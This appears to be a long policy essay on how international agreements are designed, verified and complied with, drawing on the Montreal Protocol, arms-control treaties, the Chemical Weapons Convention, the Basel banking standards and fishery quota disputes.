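Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges ranged from three to more than thirty times the limit. A new agreement in 1978 required separate ballast tanks instead. The tanks cost money and reduced cargo space, but nearly every owner fitted them. Port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues attribute the compliance to this penalty. But a tank is also much easier to inspect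 than a discharge in mid-ocean. Because the rule, the ease of inspection and the penalty all changed together, the case cannot show how much each contributed.

Downs and colleagues do not claim that deep agreements always need enforcement. They acknowledge the large arms cuts at the end of the Cold War, but question how much of this was due to treaties, since the Soviet system was collapsing at the time. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

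The two accounts fit different cases. A poor country that fails to file CFC statistics probably needs a trained official more than a sanction. But when compliance means closing a profitable factory, the government has a motive to cheat that training will not remove. A good average record of compliance is therefore least reassuring for regimes that require countries to give up substantial growth.

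### Separating a treaty's effect from its membership

States rarely join agreements that require things they don't intend to do, as a 2013 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva points out. Differences between members and non-members may therefore reflect only which states chose to join, rather than any effect of the agreement.

Political scientists have disagreed about whether a commitment to the International Monetary Fund changes how governments behave. Countries that accept Article VIII of the Fund's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. In 2000, Beth Simmons found that governments that had made this promise imposed fewer restrictions than others. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that governments tend to make the promise when they are already able to keep it. After accounting for this, she found that the promise itself had little effect. Simmons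 and Daniel Hopkins then compared countries that were similar except for the promise, and still found an effect.

Neither method fully solves the problem, because a researcher can adjust only for differences that appear in the data. The data usually omit a government's private intention to liberalise, which would lead it both to sign and to comply.

Isaksen (2018) examined the same problem in three European air-pollution agreements. For each country that ratified, she built a "synthetic" counterpart, a weighted average of other countries whose emissions had followed the same path before the agreement. Ten years later, sulphur dioxide emissions in countries that ratified the 1985 Helsinki Protocol were on average 22 per cent below those of their counterparts. The reductions under two later agreements, on nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, were 18 and 20 per cent. Earlier studies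 had found no effect for sulphur.

These effects are sizeable for agreements with little enforcement, and they are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Barrett's theory. But the agreements may not have caused all of the effect, because a government that already planned to replace its coal plants would have had a good reason to ratify, and that plan would not show up in its past emissions.

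### Did the Montreal Protocol change behaviour?

Every eligible state has joined the Montreal Protocol, which ended in a complete phase-out of CFCs. According to the theory, such a treaty should achieve little more than its members would have done separately, and Barrett suggested in 1994 that this might be true of the Protocol. In *Environment and Statecraft*, however, he counts it among the few treaties that succeed, while most hardly change what states do. The Protocol's payments and trade measures help reconcile the two judgements.

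Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested the sceptical view against cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s. Theory predicts that if each country did what suited it best given what the others were doing, cuts would rise almost linearly with national income. They found this pattern after allowing for differences in national preferences, measured mainly by political and civil freedom. Countries that had not yet ratified the Montreal Protocol cut their emissions by 41 per cent on average between 1986 and 1989, and developing countries cut theirs by more than 45 per cent although the treaty required less of them. An earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994), suggested that the treaty might be more symbolic than truly cooperative. Downs and colleagues relied on this work when they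 classed the Protocol as shallow.

The treaty itself could have produced this pattern, which weakens the evidence. A treaty that binds rich countries first would also make cuts rise with income. Cuts made before ratification may still be due to the treaty, since governments and firms knew from September 1987 that restrictions were coming.

The data are a more serious problem. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that most of the emission figures were estimates that the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, had used to fill gaps. These estimates showed larger cuts than governments reported to the UN Environment Programme, and the estimation method seems to have created a link with income. The straight-line relationship disappeared when the reported figures were used.

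Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time had only the older data, and that stocks of unsold chemicals might distort the reported figures. The point about stocks is fair. The lack of newer data may explain what governments believed, but it does not show that they made the cuts.

Swanson and Mason offer another explanation for the early cuts in developing countries. Developing countries above the consumption limit for Article 5 countries had a reason to get below it. Many also delayed ratifying until they knew how much financial help they would get. On this account, the countries were responding to the treaty even though they seemed to be acting independently. But the explanation does not work for the poorest countries, many of which were so far below the limit that they had no need to cut.

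Swanson and Mason estimated that without the Protocol, world CFC production would have tripled over fifty years. They used data from 29 countries for 1976 to 1988, when governments knew of the risk but had no joint controls, and assumed that production per person first rises with income and then falls. The income part of their equation is 3.564y − 0.111y², where y is income per person in thousands of 1986 dollars. It peaks at y = 3.564 ÷ (2 × 0.111), or about $16,000 a year. Average income in their sample was about $7,400, so most countries would have gone on increasing production for a long time.

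The tripling is a rough figure, because the peak lies close to the highest income in the sample, $17,710, and the income terms are not statistically significant by the usual standard. The projection also assumes that governments would have continued to behave as they did before 1989, although the evidence of damage to the ozone layer was becoming much stronger. Some governments would surely have tightened their own rules. Countries with few refrigerators and lower rates of skin cancer would have been much less likely to give up a cheap refrigerant on their own.

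Even the leading states did not always act when they had an interest in acting alone. The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants on its own, but world production kept growing until 1987, though more slowly than before. The first 50 per cent cut may therefore have required little of rich countries beyond what was already in their interest, but rather more than they had actually been doing. *Why cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) examined the decision to ratify and rejected free-riding as an explanation, which counts against a theory in which most countries stay out to enjoy the benefits at others' expense.

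The Protocol also changed the cost of later cuts. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* presents evidence that the Protocol's restrictions caused a substantial increase in research on alternatives to CFCs, even though the first targets were modest. If so, an estimate of depth based on the 1987 terms leaves out part of the treaty's effect. The cost c is fixed in the simple model, but a binding limit can lower it by giving firms a reason to look for substitutes. Some countries that would have refused restraint at the original cost may then find it worthwhile.

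## How weapons treaties differ

Between military rivals, the threat of later punishment may do little to deter cheating, because the cheat may have won by then. Miller points out in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) that a prisoners' dilemma in which one player can eliminate the other is a different game.

Inspections are also more dangerous between rivals because they can reveal military information. An inspector at an air base learns where the aircraft are parked and how many can fly, whereas an inspector in a refrigerator factory may learn a trade secret.

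### Enough transparency, but not too much

The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output, or $2.7 trillion, on armed forces in 2016, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Two rivals could in principle agree to the settlement that an arms race would produce and avoid paying for the race. They seldom do, and the usual explanation is that each expects the other to cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this explanation incomplete, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could let the other side inspect it.

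In the model, one state can invest in new weapons while the other watches. The weapons would win the first state a better settlement of their dispute, so without an agreement it invests. The watching state may then arm as well, impose sanctions or attack. An agreement avoids the costs of these actions, and the watching state can use what it saves to reward the first state for not arming. It withdraws the reward if it detects an effort to arm or sees the finished weapons.

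Leaving aside a small discount for time, the reward deters cheating if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period's effort produces the weapons, and τ is the chance of detecting an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the saving from the agreement, G is the value of the weapons to the cheat, and k is the cost of the effort. Suppose S is 10, k is 1, λ is 20 per cent and G is 30. Cheating is then worth 0.2 × 30 − 1, or 5, so the cheat must face at least a 50 per cent chance of losing S. That requires τ to be at least 37.5 per cent. If G is 50 instead of 30, τ must be at least 87.5 per cent.

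Spies and satellites alone may provide enough detection to sustain an agreement. If they don't, the arming state has to admit inspectors or hand over information, and what it reveals may help the other side win a war. Beyond some level of openness, the watching state would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. If inspections reach that level only when detection exceeds 60 per cent, any detection rate between the required minimum of 37.5 per cent and 60 per cent will work. If they reach it at 30 per cent, no agreement is possible, although both sides would gain from one.

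If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible in this model, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated could gain no more than if it had armed openly without an agreement. Fear of cheating therefore blocks agreements only when states also fear what else inspections would reveal.

The conflict between the two fears is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, because inspectors have to look in more places. It is also worse where other secrets are kept nearby. Plants that make nuclear material are few, large and slow, but the work of turning that material into a bomb could go on at many military bases and look like ordinary explosives testing. A ban on making the material is therefore easier to monitor safely than a ban on turning it into bombs.

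### Evidence and objections

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It went on obstructing inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, offer another explanation for the obstruction. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam, so inspectors thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have learned how to get past his bodyguards.

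Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range nuclear missiles produced a treaty in 1987. Satellites could miss these missiles because they were moved around on vehicles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Its later plan gave inspectors access to a single production plant, where a sensor could identify a banned missile leaving the gate without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals feared embarrassment more than any real loss of strength.

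The three settings that Coe and Vaynman study (Iraq, the years between the world wars, and the Cold War) account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the spending this problem caused. Officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can also cite espionage as an excuse. The missile treaty is better evidence, because the argument over inspections continued after the negotiators had settled the other terms. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds of talks, and he changed much more than the Soviet view of inspections.

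Some critics consider political obstacles before monitoring. Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that a state content with the existing order cannot reach meaningful agreements with states that want to overturn it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, asks whether adversaries will negotiate at all before asking how they would verify an agreement. In the model, states with opposed aims can still reach an agreement because even bitter enemies can save money by doing so, as in the Cold War treaties. But the model assumes that enemies can bargain.

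It also assumes that the watching state will act on what it detects. NIPP (2026), an American research institute sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is reluctant to respond to violations because it wants to protect negotiations. If a government acted on only half of the efforts it detected, the chance of detection needed in the first example would double to 75 per cent.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

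Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether this kind of fear also spoils economic agreements. Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) criticised the view that international institutions can readily get states to cooperate for mutual benefit. Grieco argued that a state may refuse an agreement that would make it richer if it is worried about "relative gains", meaning that its partner would gain more and might later become an enemy.

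Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, derived this worry from states' circumstances instead of assuming it as a preference. The states in his model care only about how well they do themselves. They refuse a deal if the losses from fighting would be small enough for the partner to turn its larger gain against them. They accept the same deal if those losses would be too great for war to be worth starting. Miller considers it more useful to explain a state's concern about relative gains in this way than to argue over whether states have it by nature.

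Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains can obstruct cooperation between two states but matter much less among many. Suppose a deal gives one country $9 billion and its partner $18 billion. If they are the only two countries, the first gains $9 billion less than the other. If there are ten countries and the first compares itself with the average of the other nine, it gains $7 billion more, because their average gain is only $2 billion.

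In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof. *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (Mosher, 2003) also disputed Snidal's result, arguing that it depended on two inaccurate assumptions. The average is certainly the wrong measure for a country with one dangerous enemy and eight harmless neighbours, because that country is in much the same position as if the enemy were the only other state.

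Relative gains are therefore most likely to block an economic agreement between a few rivals who think war is possible and can turn the gains into weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both ratified the Montreal Protocol in 1988, while they still had thousands of warheads aimed at each other. The treaty restricted refrigerants, which could not have given either country a decisive military advantage. In the same years, the United States and its allies gave up profitable trade by restricting sales of computers and machine tools to the Soviet bloc, because those goods could strengthen the bloc's armed forces.

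### The Washington Naval Treaty

By 1921 the Japanese navy took nearly a third of the government's budget, and Britain and the United States also had expensive building programmes. The treaty of 1922 capped each fleet's battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It limited each new ship to 35,000 tons, suspended most construction for ten years and required the five countries to scrap dozens of existing or half-built ships. According to Coe and Vaynman, the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade as a result.

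The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one "from one source or another". Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty did not think that would matter much.

The same governments failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which they could not have monitored without inspections. Britain objected that inspectors would discover how little it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France would then have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

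Japanese naval planners wanted a fleet 70 per cent as strong as America's, but Japan accepted 60 per cent. In return, Britain and the United States agreed not to fortify new bases in much of the western Pacific, which made it harder for their larger fleets to fight near Japan. Rivals can therefore compensate each other for accepting limits, although Japan's compensation was greater security.

Governments spent some of the savings on more cruisers, which the treaty restricted in size but not in number, until the 1930 London treaty limited those too. Japan's withdrawal then ended the system, although monitoring had not become any harder. Coe and Vaynman attribute the collapse to political changes in Japan and Germany, which fits the critics' argument better than their own.

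### American and Russian nuclear limits

The first American-Soviet limits also depended on monitoring from outside. An American proposal to freeze nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which by then made it possible to count missile silos reliably. New START, the last of the series, limited each side to 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, which made the total easier to check. These weapons have almost no civilian use, apart from the occasional satellite launch on a retired missile, so neither economy lost anything by having fewer of them.

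Saving money was only one motive for arms control. Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) argues that the superpowers also used it to contain challenges to their joint dominance. According to Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), governments also use it to seek an advantage over the other side, as the Nixon administration did when it negotiated limits on missile defences.

When New START ended in February 2026, the United States and Russia had no limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were not talking. Russia had offered to keep the main limits, and the United States had said it wanted a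 better agreement that included China.

The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept a cap on warheads. It has more than 600, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A cap that preserved those proportions would leave China with about an eighth of either rival's arsenal. Japan came to resent the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited its battleship tonnage to three-fifths of America's or Britain's.

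### Which side the treasury is on

A country with an output of $1 trillion and average military spending pays about $22 billion a year for its forces. A treaty that cut this by a tenth would save $2.2 billion a year, roughly what the country would lose from a restriction that permanently lowered its output by 0.2 per cent. Coe and Vaynman concede that perhaps half of military spending is not lost to the civilian economy, so the net gain may be smaller. Even so, a finance minister can usually welcome an arms limit, because the treasury was paying for the orders that shipyards and missile factories lose.

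Finance ministers oppose limits on productive goods because firms that earn less pay less tax. The firms' customers and workers complain as well. Defence ministries are the main opponents of arms treaties, but they may have no opinion about limits on refrigerants or tuna fishing.

Every eligible state has joined the Montreal Protocol, while rivals have mostly armed without any agreed limit. If budgets determined which treaties states agreed to, arms treaties would be common and economic ones rare, so fear seems to have been a greater obstacle than cost. But the economic treaties mostly cost little, so they are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a restriction that took a large and growing share of output.

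### When output decides military power

Suppose a technology adds one percentage point to annual growth, and military strength depends on the size of the economy. Two equal rivals agree to do without the technology and grow by 2 per cent a year instead of 3. If one of them cheats for twenty years, its economy ends up about 22 per cent larger than the other's, and so does its military budget if both spend the same share. The honest country produces 18 per cent less than it would have with the technology, and it is also the weaker power. If the treaty had limited battleships instead, the honest country would still be weaker, but it would have saved the cost of building them. Under a treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, it would have lost only money.

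Full compliance can also upset the balance, because the same rule slows growth more in a country that relies more on the technology. Compensating that country with money is a poor remedy, since it can spend the money on weapons. The country that falls behind must also trust the other not to exploit its lead later, but states may be unable to make such promises credible (Powell 2006). Each side will therefore fight hard over the initial terms. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) argues that the longer an agreement is likely to last, the more each party stands to gain by holding out for a better share.

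Growth builds up slowly, so after one year the cheat is only 1 per cent ahead. The other side has time to notice and respond, as it would have had when a rival built a battleship. It cannot count on that time if the technology gives a military advantage before it makes much difference to output, as many officials in Washington and Beijing expect of AI.

Aviation came close to this case between the wars. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended and the military one began. In principle, governments could have restricted the civilian industry as well. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar ban on all motor vehicles, which would have made it easy to detect a country preparing a mechanised army but would also have deprived every country of lorries and tractors. Their model does not cover agreements that sacrifice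 civilian output.

The Allies supervised German industry closely after 1918, including civil aviation, and both Britain and France thought the supervision worked. Germany accepted this supervision because it had lost the war. But from 1925 it secretly trained military pilots at Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union, where the Allies had no inspectors.

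## Separating forbidden uses from permitted ones

In much of the chemical industry, civilian and military uses are as hard to separate as they were in aviation between the wars. A ban on every chemical that can kill would shut down makers of plastics, pesticides and ink. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by banning such chemicals only when they are intended for use as weapons.

### Chemicals and their purposes

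Under the Convention's definition, published by the OPCW, toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) are chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit it. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Diplomats call this rule the "general purpose criterion". Under it, a liquid used to make ink can be legal or a chemical weapon, depending on what its owner intends to do with it. The rule also covers chemicals not yet invented, so a state cannot escape the ban by designing a new poison.

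Inspectors can compare the amount of a chemical bought with the amount its permitted uses require, even though they cannot observe the buyer's intentions. A printing company that needs 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year has an obvious reason to buy 5 tonnes, while a country with no ink industry has no obvious reason to buy 500.

The Convention supplements this criterion with three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to identify which of its thousands of factories a government must report. The schedules only identify chemicals for verification and do not define chemical weapons, according to OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Members may transfer these only to one another, in small amounts, and for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, according to WTO's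 *International export regulations and controls*. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 contains those that industry may make in bulk.

Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2 because it is a precursor of mustard gas. A site must declare it after making, processing or consuming more than 1 tonne in a year, according to *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-2*, a page by NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention. Routine inspections apply only above 10 tonnes, as NACWC's *Thresholds* explains. An ink maker that blends 800 kilograms a year into its products does not have to declare it. If it used 5 tonnes, it would have to file a declaration, and if it used 12 tonnes, inspectors could also visit. The ban itself applies to any amount, so 800 kilograms kept for making mustard gas is still a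 chemical weapon.

Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics. It is in Schedule 3, where the rules are looser. According to the treaty text in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, only sites that produce more than 30 tonnes a year must declare it, and routine inspections begin above 200 tonnes. Producers report their output in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. The declaration threshold is thirty times the one for thiodiglycol, although phosgene, unlike thiodiglycol, is ready to use as a weapon. The schedules thus reflect the burden of paperwork on industry as well as the danger of each chemical.

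A plant that makes unlisted chemicals may still have equipment that could make listed ones, so the Convention also covers "other chemical production facilities". The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, defines these as sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many nerve and blister agents. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

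The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules can lag behind the development of new agents. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any schedule. It was already a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, but no rule required a laboratory to declare a small stock of it. The parties added three families of chemicals and one single chemical to Schedule 1 in 2019, the first such change since the Convention took effect, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022).

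States can also interpret permitted purposes broadly. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia regarded this as law enforcement, which the Convention allows. The parties did not settle the question until 2021, when they voted that spraying such chemicals is not legitimate law enforcement.

### Exemptions under the Montreal Protocol

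The Montreal Protocol limits substances whatever their owner intends, but its definition of "production" excludes any amount that is destroyed by approved methods or used up entirely as feedstock, meaning raw material for other chemicals. Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, an ozone-depleting solvent, turns 950 tonnes into other products and destroys 30 by approved methods. Its production under the treaty is 20 tonnes. A country whose limit is zero may still make any amount, provided that all of it goes to feedstock or approved destruction. The parties added the steam plasma arc to the list of approved destruction methods at their Kigali meeting in November 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

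Other exemptions need the parties' consent. A use is "essential" if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and has no acceptable substitute. CFC inhalers for asthma qualified for years. The "critical use" exemption covers methyl bromide, a fumigant that American strawberry growers relied on. For either exemption, a government nominates the use, a technical panel reviews it, and the parties approve a quantity for a limited period. For 2005, when developed countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, the parties allowed the United States more than a third of its 1991 consumption, a share that fell to about 1 per cent by 2016.

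The exemption for feedstock has no ceiling and needs no renewal. Negotiators granted it because they expected only 0.5 per cent of feedstock to leak into the air, as MIT's *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years* explains. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts typical emissions at 3.6 per cent of production. Negotiators also expected feedstock use to decline, but Eos' *Repairing the Ozone Layer May Take Longer Than Expected* reports that it rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, partly because manufacturers need ozone-depleting chemicals to make the gases that replaced CFCs.

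Feedstock use in 2024 was 2.6 times its 2000 level, and the leak rate was about seven times what had been assumed. Together these imply emissions almost 19 times as high as negotiators would have expected if use had stayed level. Reimann and colleagues project that leakage at this rate could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years (range six to eleven). That would put recovery at about 2073, according to *Study Finds Leakage of CCl4 Used as HFO Feedstock*.

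The contrast with methyl bromide suggests that exemptions are safer when they expire unless the parties renew them. But the contrast may also reflect differences in demand, since growers found other fumigants while demand for the products made from feedstock kept rising.

The exemption also makes violations harder to identify, because air samples show how much gas escaped but not whether it came from a permitted or a forbidden process. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used about 12,000 air samples from two sites to estimate that the region emitted about 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year. Uses that release the chemical, such as cleaning, should have ended by 2010. If feedstock plants leak 4.3 per cent, the 2026 study's rate for this chemical, about 177,000 tonnes of legal use a year would account for all the emissions. If they leak 0.5 per cent, it would take 1.5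 million tonnes, and it would be more reasonable to suspect illegal use.

### Risk weights for bank loans

The Basel standards weight loans by risk when they set a bank's required capital. Regulators have no list of forbidden loans, because almost any loan can be productive and the danger comes from holding too many risky ones with too little capital.

The first Basel accord weighted all ordinary company loans at 100 per cent, so a loan to a sound manufacturer needed as much capital as one to a struggling rival. The rival probably paid more interest, so the rule encouraged banks to take risks. In 2004 the Basel Committee agreed that banks could estimate the risk themselves if their supervisors approved the models.

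Suppose a bank has lent $60 million to home buyers, each of whom borrowed between 60 and 80 per cent of the value of the house, and $40 million to companies without credit ratings. Under the current standard method, the mortgages have a weight of 30 per cent and the company loans 100 per cent. A bank that uses its own model estimates how likely each borrower is to default within a year and how much of the loan it would then lose. Say it puts the chance of default at 0.5 per cent for both groups, and the loss at 15 per cent of a mortgage and 40 per cent of a company loan. The Committee's formula then gives a weight of about 12 per cent for the mortgages and about 62 per cent for the company loans, if the company loans have an average of two and a half years to run.

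| | Loans ($ million) | Standard weight | Standard weighted total | Model weight | Model weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 60 | 30% | 18.0 | 12% | 7.2 |
| Company loans | 40 | 100% | 40.0 | 62% | 24.8 |
| Total | 100 | | 58.0 | | 32.0 |
| Capital at 8 per cent | | | 4.64 | | 2.56 |

The model reduces the required capital by almost half. A second bank with identical loans might estimate the companies' chance of default at 0.25 per cent. Its risk weight for the loans would then be about 44 per cent, and it would need only $1.98 million of capital.

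In 2013 the Basel Committee published a comparison that found such disagreements among 32 large banks assessing the same borrowers. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For the outliers, the differences could move a capital ratio of 10 per cent up or down by as much as two percentage points. This does not prove that banks deliberately underestimated risk, because governments and large companies seldom default, and honest modellers with so little data can easily disagree. The Committee also attributed most of the variation in banks' average risk weights to real differences in what they owned. But a bank profits from a low estimate of risk, and a supervisor may find it hard to show that the estimate is wrong before the loans go bad.

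In 2017 the Committee agreed on a remedy called an output floor, which prevents a bank's weighted total from falling below 72.5 per cent of the total under the standard method. In the example, 72.5 per cent of $58 million is $42.05 million, so both banks need $3.36 million of capital, regardless of their models' results. The floor applies to the bank's total, so a low estimate for one group of loans can still offset a high one for another.

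The floor limits how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model, but it also penalises a bank whose loans really are safe. Once the floor applies, lending to a strong unrated company instead of a weak one no longer reduces the capital a bank needs, which partly restores the fault of the first accord.

### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies to find out when civilian uses hinder arms control. It builds on the inspection dilemma that Coe and Vaynman described.

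Vaynman and Volpe classify technologies by distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one. It depends on whether the two look different, are developed differently and are found in different places, and on how quickly a state could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they see more that is unrelated to the agreement when integration is high.

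| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Fewest obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements with limited inspections or none: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements: cyber weapons, recent drones |

When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, Soviet missiles were hard to tell apart from space rockets because both used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American negotiators dropped the demand for inspections. Coe and Vaynman had attributed the 1972 agreement to better satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the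 rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart.

Forbidden uses of spacecraft were hard to separate from permitted ones. By the late 1970s, a craft that could dock with a satellite for repairs could also wreck it, and satellites had many military and commercial uses. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the United States could not find a way to show that it was harmless. The same two governments signed missile agreements in 1979 and 1987, so hostility alone does not explain the failures.

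Because technologies change, the study covers 29 episodes. Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 of them, moderate support in one and neutral evidence in five. This tally is weaker evidence than it looks, because they scored both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and some of their predictions are loose. For example, they count the failed missile freeze as strong support, although they expect that states can often overcome the obstacles in cases of that type.

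A bigger problem is that Vaynman and Volpe score chemical and modern biological technology alike but classify them differently. They rate both as having few military uses and many civilian ones, with the two hard to tell apart. Yet they put chemicals among the technologies that intrusive inspections can control, and biology in the dead zone. The classification matches what happened, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention has none, but the two scores cannot explain the difference. The quantity of material a weapons programme needs may explain it. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, so a threshold set in tonnes helps inspectors recognise a military stockpile. Bacteria multiply, so even the small amount in a legitimate laboratory may be enough to start a weapons programme.

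Vaynman and Volpe expect military artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone too. For such technologies, they suggest rules on what states do rather than on what they possess, although other countries could then respond only after the damage was done.

### Restrictions without a weapon

The study covers only technologies that can themselves be weapons or carry them, so it excludes CFCs and bank loans. Its two questions are still useful for both.

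Carbon tetrachloride for feedstock looks the same as carbon tetrachloride for cleaning metal, so permitted and forbidden uses are hard to tell apart. But inspectors at a chemical works would learn trade secrets at most, and hardly anything about a country's defences. The main difficulty is detecting forbidden uses, and the Montreal Protocol avoids much of it by phasing out most uses together. Making CFC-11 was illegal for nearly any purpose, so nobody had to find out what the Chinese factories wanted it for. Inspectors need to establish the purpose only for exempted uses. A blanket ban is therefore easier to check, but its economic cost is acceptable only when users have substitutes for most of what they give up.

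A safe bank loan and a dangerous one may differ only in the borrower's chance of repaying, which nobody knows for certain. Banks also lend to every part of the economy, and checking a bank's estimates of repayment means reading its customers' accounts. By Vaynman and Volpe's criteria this would be a dead zone, yet many countries apply the Basel standards. One reason is that a reckless foreign bank is not a military threat. Another is that each country's own supervisors read these accounts, so no foreign inspector has to see them. But other governments must then trust supervisors who may want their own country's banks to win business.

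## Quotas, grace periods and payments

Once governments have agreed on what a limit covers, they have to divide it. Even if they accept the same total, a larger share for one country leaves less for the others.

Most claims to a share rest on past use, the location of the resource or need. Sharing by past use suits countries that already have the boats or factories. Under the original Montreal Protocol, each developed country had to cut its CFC consumption to half the 1986 level, so a country that had used twice as much as its neighbour could go on using twice as much. Such a rule disrupts business least, because firms have already invested to suit those quantities. But it favours the countries that did most of the damage, and a country that sees the rule coming has a reason to use more while the use still counts towards its share.

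Location matters mainly for fish. A coastal state claims a share that matches how much of the stock lives in its waters and for how much of the year, a measure fisheries scientists call "zonal attachment". Poor countries, which have used little in the past and want room to grow, usually argue from need.

These principles can produce different quotas. Suppose two countries share a fish stock with an agreed catch limit of 100,000 tonnes. Country A took 80 per cent of past catches, but 60 per cent of the fish now live in country B's waters. If each sets its own quota by the principle that suits it, A takes 80,000 tonnes and B takes 60,000. Both accept the limit, but together they exceed it by 40 per cent.

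### Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic

Mackerel migrate through the waters of the European Union, Britain, Norway, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland, and Russian boats catch them in international waters. In the mid-2000s the fish began to spread north-west. Iceland had caught hardly any before, but it landed more than 100,000 tonnes in 2008 and demanded a share that reflected where the fish now were. The EU and Norway based their claims on their decades of catches.

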